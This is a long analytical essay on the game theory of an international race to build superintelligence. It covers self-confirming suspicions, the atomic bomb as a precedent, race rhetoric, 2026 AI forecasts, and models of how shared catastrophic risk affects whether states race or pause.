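B's beliefs about A matter only if B is also in the middle range, where its choice depends on A's. Suppose both states put feasibility at 0.25, but A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is a firm believer who will invest regardless. A will then invest if it thinks a hesitant B has more than about a 29% chance of investing, since that puts the overall chance that B invests just over 0.5 (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29). A hesitant B may be reasoning about A in the same way, so both can end up investing because each suspects that the other suspects it, even though both are hesitant and neither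 has yet made any plans.

A can easily misjudge B's motive, because a frightened rival and an ambitious one build the same laboratories. A frightened B might stop once A had convincingly stopped, while an ambitious B would treat A's restraint as a chance to win. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the engineer Eric Drexler's blog, says the uncertainties that leading powers should expect include what an adversary knows about their own AI. Its example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

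### How a suspicion confirms itself

Suppose that neither state is building the technology, but B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is. At *p* = 0.25, that chance is too low for B to invest. A then opens an enormous data centre to serve its ordinary businesses. B thinks there is a 90% chance that A would do this if it were building the technology and a 30% chance if it weren't. In 100 such situations, A would open the data centre in 27 of the 30 where it was building the technology and 21 of the 70 where it wasn't. B's estimate therefore rises to 27 out of 48, or 56%, and B invests.

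A now sees that B has a real programme. A knows that it wasn't building anything itself, so B's programme looks unprovoked. A concludes that B wants to dominate and starts its own programme. When B finds out, it decides that it was right about the data centre. Each government can now point to the other's programme as proof of its suspicions, although neither has lied or made a careless inference.

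Drexler likewise argues that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a similar "snowball effect" in trade policy. As Washington tightens export restrictions to hold back Chinese AI, a cornered China looks for leverage against the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. American officials may then see China's response as further evidence that the restrictions were right.

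So far the two states have chosen at the same time. If a head start matters, each also has a reason to go first. Suppose the first to invest wins 70% of the time when the other follows. At *p* = 0.25, the second state's expected loss is then 26 if it follows and 25 if it stays out, so following isn't worthwhile. A state that waits for proof of its rival's programme will therefore be too late to respond, while a state that goes first has an expected loss of only 5. A state that can be sure of being first should invest if it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival otherwise will, compared with 50% when the two chose at the same time. Acting early because a rival would otherwise act first is called *preemption*, and it allows much weaker suspicions to set off a programme.

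### The German bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a state building a weapon because it expected a rival to build one. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium atoms could split, and physicists elsewhere soon realised that this might make a bomb possible. One of them, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, worked with a few colleagues to draft a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter described the possible bomb and ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists at an institute in Berlin were repeating American experiments on uranium.

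Neither observation proved that Germany was building a bomb, just as the data centre in the illustration proved nothing about A. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with only $6,000 for experiments. The large investment came after a bomb began to look feasible. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Earlier estimates, for ordinary uranium, had run to tons. Their figure was too low, but it changed minds. They also argued that no shelter would protect against a German bomb, and that the most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with another. In 1941, a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, which helped persuade the Americans. The US Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project in 1942.

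Germany began its research in 1939, but by 1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the work small. In the terms of the illustration, Germany stayed out because its own estimate of *p* was low, not because of American restraint. In November 1944 Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. In April 1945 it found their last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

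Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He justified the work to himself by reasoning that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he left by Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why others had stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried about their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

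Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the first test in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August. The illustration helps to explain why the project continued after its original purpose was gone. A state that has already spent 9 of the 10 will finish if 20*p* is more than the remaining 1, so any chance of success above 5% is enough, even with no rival. By late 1944 the Americans had built most of what they needed, success looked much more likely than in 1941, and they had found other uses for the weapon, so news about Germany that might have prevented the project three years earlier could no longer stop it.

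Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, attribute the Manhattan Project's preference for speed over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had privately urged delay for more calculations. The paper also quotes Einstein's remark, printed in *Newsweek* in 1947, that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

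Einstein's regret depends on knowledge he couldn't have had in 1939. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and a supply of uranium, and losing to it would have been about as bad as any defeat a government could imagine. On that evidence it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. The fear turned out to be mistaken, and for much of the American project Germany was no longer competing to build one.

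Their project then helped start a Soviet one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans probably had a bomb programme. Hiroshima removed any doubt governments still had that a bomb could be built. Two weeks later Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb, and his scientists tested one in 1949.

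### Talking about a race

In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote the recommendation, thought in 2025 that no AGI race was yet under way, although Americans had been talking about one for years.

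Academics soon worried about the effects of such talk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater danger of conflict. They saw some basis for the narrative, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitious goals. Later critics make a stronger claim. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes the rhetoric and lobbying as creating "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". An essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (June 2026) likewise argues that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself true.

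The illustration suggests how a race could start. When an American executive warns that China is racing, officials in Washington raise their estimate of *q*. If he adds that defeat would end democracy, they also raise their estimate of how bad losing would be. Chinese officials can read the same speech and learn that influential Americans think the technology is feasible, expect China to build it, and want the United States to build it first. All three give a hesitant Chinese government reason to expect an American programme.

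There is at least one first-hand report of this effect, published in Transformer. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, whose first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told one of the meetings there that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how American rhetoric can weaken the people in China who favour restraint.

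Many people who talk about a race have something to gain from doing so. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

The defence contractor Palantir has warned against letting China and Russia own AI, and has won military contracts worth up to $10 billion. But officials with nothing to sell shared the fear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who found President Biden's senior staff "unusually blunt in private" about weighing every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. Whether such warnings are sincere makes little difference to the argument about self-fulfilment, because a government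 that believes them will invest just as much either way.

However, American talk of a race can start one only if Chinese leaders think superintelligence is plausible but not yet likely enough to build. If they think it very unlikely, speeches won't persuade them to build it, and if they think it likely enough, they will build it anyway. The talk also has to change their expectations by more than American chip purchases and export controls already do.

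The record since 2017 gives the claim limited support. Transformer says that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. If that is right, years of American talk about a race have not yet pushed the Chinese state into one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may later feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. The talk may have had more effect in the United States, where it has helped to justify export controls, larger military budgets and lighter regulation.

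### When the rival is real

Those who favour racing reply that a government which ignores a real rival could lose everything. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing commonly add that China would race whatever the United States did. On that view, if the United States held back, the race would still happen and the United States would lose it.

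The illustration gives this reply some support. A state can mistakenly stay out when its rival invests, or mistakenly invest when its rival would have stayed out. At *p* = 0.25, either mistake lowers its payoff by 5 compared with the right choice. At *p* = 0.4, the first mistake lowers it by 14 and the second by only 2. A state therefore has more reason to risk the second mistake when the technology looks more feasible.

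These figures assume that a false alarm leaves the rival's plans unchanged. If investing provokes a rival that would otherwise have stayed out, the state ends up with −26 at *p* = 0.4 instead of 0, so the false alarm loses it 26 rather than 2. A false alarm becomes the worse mistake once the chance of provoking the rival is above one half. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether China's decisions depend on what the United States does. If they do, an American programme meant as insurance could cause the loss it was supposed to prevent. Otherwise, Washington needs only to estimate how likely China is to build.

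A programme can also draw a rival into the race by lowering the rival's costs. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks so readily through copying, distillation and reverse engineering that racing ahead often speeds competitors up. Suppose leaks from A's programme cut B's cost of investing from 10 to 4. With A already in the race, B would win only half the time, so at *p* = 0.5 the prize alone is worth 5 to B. That is less than the original cost but more than the new one, so B will now invest even if it doesn't fear losing to A.

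A government that takes a rival seriously can try to find out what the rival is doing before deciding whether to build. At *p* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.5, a state loses 12.5 on average whether it invests or stays out. If it could learn the rival's decision before making its own, it would invest only when necessary and lose 10 on average, so the knowledge is worth 2.5, a quarter of the programme's cost. The United States was slow to seek such knowledge in the Second World War. Its Alsos intelligence mission began work in late 1943, more than a year after the Army took over the bomb project. Good intelligence is harder to get if the rival can hide its programme, and a government that finds nothing may still not feel safe.

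### How forecasts moved in 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. The Independent reports in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that the group moved its forecasts later at the end of December. Kokotajlo's new estimate was "around 2030", and the group's revised prediction for superintelligence was 2034.

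In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August.

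The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

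Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their various methods now give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. These forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate, which has a wide range and is based on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see.

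Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks the companies' statements should have persuaded people months earlier.

If a government took the November range for *p* in the illustration, at 35% it would invest if it thought its rival was more than about 21% likely to invest, and at 65% it would invest whatever it expected its rival to do. Because the forecast is public, it can also change all three beliefs at once. An American official who reads it may think superintelligence more feasible, expect Chinese officials to have reached the same conclusion, and suspect that they now expect an American programme. Lifland and colleagues instead want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international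 agreement. They also warn that if an American company trained a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe.

Forecasts may move later, as they did in December 2025, but a government can't recover what it has already spent on data centres. A programme that began when the forecast dates looked close may continue after they move later, as work on the nearly finished bomb did.

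In the illustration, a feasible technology also lets the winner inflict a loss of 100 on its rival, so *p* should be the chance that AI both surpasses experts by 2028 and gives the winner a decisive advantage. Suppose a government thinks AI has a 50% chance of surpassing experts by then, and a 20% chance of bringing a decisive advantage if it does. Its *p* is then only 0.1, and it shouldn't invest on these grounds even if it is certain that its rival will.

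## Why might the risk of catastrophe fail to stop a race?

Fear of a rival can lead a government to join a race it would rather avoid. Game theorists disagree about whether a larger fear, that superintelligence could ruin winner and loser alike, would lead it to withdraw. Some conclude that states would race however terrible the catastrophe, and others that a terrible enough catastrophe would make restraint in each state's own interest. They use much the same mathematics, and most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions about what happens when one side holds back.

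### A 15% chance of ruin

Suppose two equally capable states can each race to superintelligence or pause. Pausing means building slowly enough to be safe, so one of them still wins eventually. A state that races alone always finishes first, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to each state. If *C* is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

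Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. The 15% is therefore a judgement, and a different figure would change all the thresholds below.

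First suppose that the total risk is 15% whether one state races or both do. A state whose rival is racing faces that 15% whatever it does. If it races too, it also has an even chance of winning in the 85% of cases that end safely, so its expected result is 0.425 − 0.15*C*. If it pauses, it gets −0.15*C*. The *C* terms cancel, so racing is better by 0.425 whether the catastrophe is a bad recession or the end of humanity.

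If the rival pauses, a state's better choice depends on *C*. If both pause, there is no catastrophe and each state has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 2.33.

| One state's expected result | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2.5 | *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
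| It pauses alone | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.75 |
| Both race, total risk still 15% | 0.28 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| Both race, each adding its own 15% | 0.08 | −0.33 | −1.03 |

When *C* is 1, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, they are in a trust dilemma. The greater danger makes mutual restraint stable, but mutual racing remains stable too. Two states that expect each other to race will still race, and each will end up with −0.33 instead of the 0.50 it would have had if both held back.

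Suppose instead that each racing project has an independent 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. With two projects the total risk is 1 − 0.85², or nearly 28%, so a state that joins its rival in racing adds almost 13 percentage points. If the rival races, racing is then better than pausing only if *C* is below about 2.83. When *C* is 5, pausing is better whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other.

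### Tan's "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives the most developed version of the cancellation argument. In its model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. The prize is worth *V*, deploying costs *I*, the chance that the AI is safe is π, and a catastrophe does damage *D* to each state. The state that deploys first is the leader. The follower still gets a share *S* of the prize, though Tan expects *S* to be close to zero.

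Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Both lines contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it doesn't affect whether a state would rather lead or follow. Leading is better once the prize exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π). But a state expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A state there expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

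With the same 15% risk, no share for the follower and a deployment cost of 0.1, a state would rather lead whenever the prize is worth more than about 0.12. If the damage from a catastrophe, *D*, is 10, the state can expect to gain only when the prize is worth more than 1.88. For a prize worth 1, it expects to lose 0.75 by deploying and 1.5 by following. A larger *D* raises the second threshold but not the first, which widens the range of prizes for which a state would rather lead despite expecting a loss. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone, would do little by itself to slow the race. He thinks only a change in the payoffs would slow it, such as making developers liable or sharing the prize.

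Only the size of the catastrophe cancels out, so its probability still affects whether a state prefers to lead. If the chance of a safe outcome fell from 85% to 10%, a state would prefer to lead only if the prize were worth at least 1, rather than 0.12. If catastrophe were nearly certain, the winner would almost certainly lose the prize too, so even a state that did not care about ruin would have little reason to hurry.

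Tan contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where a larger *D* does make a first strike less attractive because a state that doesn't strike keeps its cities. But he assumes that if one state waits, a nuclear rival will also wait, while an AI rival will deploy. He reasons that the threat of retaliation restrains a nuclear rival, whereas the winner of an AI race would face no retaliation. This doesn't account for a rival that holds back because it fears its own AI.

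*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, treats the two situations as very similar. In its nuclear example, each side gets 0 if both refrain and −4 if both strike. If one side strikes while the other refrains, the striker gets −2 because of the retaliation and the other side gets −5. These payoffs also make the nuclear example a trust dilemma.

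Tan's equations also let safety improve with time, but he compares leading and following at a single moment of deployment. In that comparison, the follower gains no extra safety by waiting, because the leader has already deployed. He leaves out the case that advocates of a pause care about, in which both states wait and π rises for both.

### Does holding back make the world safer?

The cancellation depends on the second racer adding nothing to the danger. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines two parties who must each decide whether to start the kind of self-improvement that Good described. If such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody yet knows which, then starting two is no riskier than starting one. But the risks add up if disasters come from mistakes specific to each project. Conitzer suspects that the truth is somewhere in between.

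When *C* is large, the in-between case is much closer than it seems to the case where the risks add up. Suppose a second racer raises the total risk from 15% to 16%. Racing against a racer is then worthwhile only if *C* is below 42. If the second racer adds only a tenth of a percentage point, the limit is about 425. A recession would probably fall below both limits, but many people would say that human extinction is thousands of times worse than winning is good. The larger the catastrophe, the smaller the added risk needed to deter a second racer. Tan's result holds exactly only for a state that thinks its own racing adds no risk.

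A second racer could add risk in several ways. For example, the loser might go on to build a dangerous AI of its own. The LessWrong post assumes that the first superintelligence would prevent this, but its author accepts in the comments that without that assumption, pausing can be the best choice whatever the rival does, across a range of high risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons and the option of a first strike makes things worse, but adding risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

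A pause also has to reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile. In the example, it removes the risk completely, which is optimistic. If careful development still carried a 10% risk, a state with a pausing rival would prefer to race until *C* reached 8, rather than 2.33. People who think nobody knows how to use the extra time well therefore have a reason to doubt the value of a pause, even if they are very worried about catastrophe.

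A state may even believe that its racing makes the world safer. A 2023 article in Time imagines people on thin ice, one of whom knows that sprinting could drown them all but thinks Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than he would. Suppose a state thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins. If the rival races, racing is then better than holding back by 0.45 + 0.05*C*, where *C* is how bad the state thinks a catastrophe would be. The catastrophe term now favors racing, so the more a state fears catastrophe, the more it wants to race.

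Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. Tan concludes that a warning shot could speed up a race between people who think this way.

But the premium exists only while the rival is racing. If the rival pauses, the state that trusts itself more gets 0.9 − 0.1*C* from racing alone and 0.5 from pausing, so it should pause once *C* is above 4. A developer that races only because its competitors are careless should therefore want to stop if those competitors stop.

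### Would the rival stop too?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, find more room for restraint than Tan does, in a very similar model. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*. A country gains by accelerating against a restrained rival if:

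(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if it is larger than *c*, and in a trust dilemma, which the report calls a coordination game, if it is smaller. With the example's payoffs, the change comes when *C* is about 3.33. This is higher than 2.33 because the winner in the RAND model keeps the prize even if catastrophe strikes. The condition also makes the speed a country gains by neglecting safety matter as much as the severity of the catastrophe. If accelerating raised its chance of winning only from 50% to 60%, the change would come at a *C* of 0.67.

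If a rival is already accelerating, *c* no longer affects a country's choice, since one reckless country is enough to bring the full cost on both. Abraham and colleagues agree with Tan about this case, noting that in all the games they analysed, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. Tan attributes their different conclusions to timing. Abraham and colleagues study countries that have yet to choose, while he studies a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given.

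But a race can be under way without being impossible to stop. The question for each state is how likely its rival is to pause if it does. In the example with a shared 15% risk, pausing is the better choice if the chance that the rival will pause is above:

0.425 / (0.15*C* + 0.075)

That comes to about 52% when *C* is 5, 14% when it is 20 and 3% when it is 100. The size of the catastrophe doesn't matter to a state that is certain its rival will race, but if the state has even a slight doubt, a bad enough catastrophe makes pausing worthwhile.

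Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion without numbers. In a trust dilemma, the more a state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, the more doubt about its rival it can tolerate. An agreement therefore wouldn't need nearly perfect verification that the other side is complying. Advocates of racing often say it would, but their claim fits a prisoner's dilemma. Building superintelligence would probably also take huge data centres that are easy to see from outside, so states could do some of the checking without each other's permission.

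Conitzer suggests how two sensible parties could get stuck in the bad outcome. Two neighbours share a duplex that may be extremely flammable, and both like candles. If either neighbour's candle burns the house down, both lose everything, so each might as well enjoy candles while the other does. They formed the habit when candles were small and harmless. Now only very large ones are on sale, and each still expects the other to light one. AI developers have similarly spent years pushing ahead with systems that posed little danger of catastrophe, and may go on expecting everyone to push ahead after the danger has grown. Conitzer thinks people ought to be able to coordinate to avoid this, and the arithmetic supports this view, but both sides have to change their expectations at about the same time.

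How soon AGI might arrive also affects whether restraint lasts. In a second version of the RAND model, countries choose in each round whether to accelerate, until one of them builds AGI, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. The gain from jumping ahead therefore matters only if AGI arrives. Suppose that gain is 0.35, as in the RAND model when *C* is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as countries earn about 0.04 more per round at the baseline pace than by accelerating. At 50%, they have to earn 0.35 more.

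Shorter forecasts therefore make restraint harder to keep, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. The condition for restraint may also be hard to meet however far away AGI is, because a developer that releases better models sooner can usually expect to earn more from them. If countries can detect cheating and punish it by accelerating permanently, restraint can survive under different conditions, but these still require that AGI isn't imminent or that the rewards for patience are large.

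### Is defeat as bad as catastrophe?

So far a safe loss has been worth 0, worse than winning but not a disaster. Katzke and Futerman take a much darker view. They start from a version of defensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states put their own survival first. The worst outcomes for a state are then being at the complete mercy of an enemy and human extinction, which would end the state too. The theory gives no reason to rank one above the other.

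In their example, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control and endangering humanity. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, and that this would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it chooses the 10% risk over the 20% risk and builds. The decision is rational by its own standards, although a Chinese victory might have left humanity alive.

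Some people would rank the outcomes differently. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the American atomic bomb and discussed the fear that its first test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

Even so, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. The 20% is an estimate of what China will do, and if inspections or an agreement brought it below 10%, the same self-interested government would stop. They mainly argue that the case for racing undermines itself. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence gives its owner power over every other military, but that much power would also make a war to prevent it more likely and a loss of control more disastrous.

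It creates a danger at home as well. The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over their own country's army, courts and voters, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Given these dangers, each state would rather hold back if the other did. (Two entries in the paper's payoff table seem to be the wrong way round, but the text makes the intended ranking clear.)

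A shorter, less technical version of Tan's argument, published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, also relies on the fear of defeat. According to this version, states will race towards a probable catastrophe because they consider guaranteed defeat worse. The cancellation argument doesn't need this claim. It would apply even to a government that thought extinction a million times worse than defeat, as long as holding back did nothing to prevent extinction. Someone can reject either argument and still accept the other.

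How much the fear of defeat matters depends on what both sides agree to when they hold back. If they agree only to a slower, safer race, each still has an even chance of losing, but if they agree not to build superintelligence at all, neither loses. The table gives the value of *C* above which a state would rather hold back than race, if it knows that its rival is holding back and that racing carries a 15% risk.

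| If both hold back | Defeat worth 0 | Defeat worth −5 | Defeat as bad as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build slowly and one wins | 2.33 | 19 | Never |
| Nobody builds | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 |

A government that dreads defeat as much as extinction would never agree to the slower contest, because it would be exchanging a 15% chance of the worst outcome for a 50% chance. But it might well agree that nobody should build, because its dread of defeat then has no effect on the decision. The LessWrong post makes the same point about the second row, where the threshold depends only on the chance of catastrophe and on how bad catastrophe is compared with winning. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to meet it.

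Such governments may therefore find a temporary pause harder to agree on than a lasting ban, although a ban would have to hold for as long as anyone could build superintelligence.

### Four situations

Roussel and colleagues combine several of these considerations in one model, in which each combination of circumstances leads to one of four situations:

- *Safe Harmony*: both states pause out of self-interest.
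- *Preemption*: both states race, and no other outcome is stable.
- *Trust*: both racing and both pausing are stable, so the result depends on what each expects.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Luck affects who wins in their model, so a lone racer usually wins but not always. The risk of catastrophe depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses while its rival races therefore still has some chance of finishing first with a safe system. That chance slightly lowers the total risk, so *C* does not cancel out. Their formulas give these results for two equal states. *W*, the winner's advantage, is 1 when the contest is winner-take-all, and σ measures uncertainty.

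| | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |

If losing safely is less bad, restraint becomes stable at a lower *C*. Greater uncertainty has an even larger effect. When one of two equal states races and the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time at the lower level of uncertainty and 68% at the higher one.

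In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, somebody always wins, so σ measures how strongly luck affects who wins. They interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but that doubt would need a separate term.

The outcome also depends on the gap in capability. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.35. If it is above about 3.56, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other. Between those values, the game is Subversion. The leader prefers to pause because it is very likely to win anyway, but the laggard accepts the risk of racing because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A large lead can therefore make the leader more careful and leave the laggard as the main source of danger. If China were behind and thought the risk moderate, an American policy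 aimed only at restraining American developers would not address that danger.

The model has one round and two states, and it ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence, and that treating states as single-minded leaves out elections and other domestic pressures on governments.

### What the contestants seem to believe

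Whether *C* is high enough for restraint depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that *C* is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause; the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries later that year; and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These examples show growing concern, but they don't measure how a government would weigh catastrophe against losing to a rival. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the same model, accepts that current spending and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

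Company leaders have been more explicit. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. If they also thought a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, their own estimates would put them in a trust dilemma. But a comment on the post points out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. That raises the value of winning and lowers *C*, so such a leader could take the danger seriously and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

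The United States and China accelerated AI development in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were warning about catastrophe. Tan thinks this fits his model, but it fits other explanations equally well. Leaders may not have believed the warnings, may have thought the prize worth the risk, or may have misjudged their own interests.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, develops the last possibility. She compares developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. Their hurry is not evidence of whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If she is right, some contestants might stop once they understood the danger. But a government in Tan's suicide region already understands it, and would stop only if it had reason to think its rival would stop too.

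## How does competition affect speed and safety?

A developer that has decided to race must also choose how fast to go and how many precautions to skip. Economists have studied the choice of speed since the 1970s, mostly through patent races. AI races add a danger that winners and losers share, which reverses some of the older conclusions.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Suppose two firms want a patent worth 100, and a burst of extra effort costs 5. If they are level, the burst raises a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, which is worth 10, so the effort is worthwhile. If one firm is far behind, the same burst might raise its chance only from 2% to 4%, which is worth 2. That firm saves its money, and the leader then has less reason to hurry.

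In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that when firms watch and respond to each other's progress, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors showed in 1983 that even a small lead can make a rival drop out if the rival can't leapfrog the leader. A field of many firms can therefore shrink to one, which then slows down.

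On this theory, the frontier AI companies should race hard because they are only weeks apart, and companies far behind should give up. But an AI laggard can also copy the leader cheaply or skip safety work, options that these patent models leave out. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard sometimes raced even when the leader paused.

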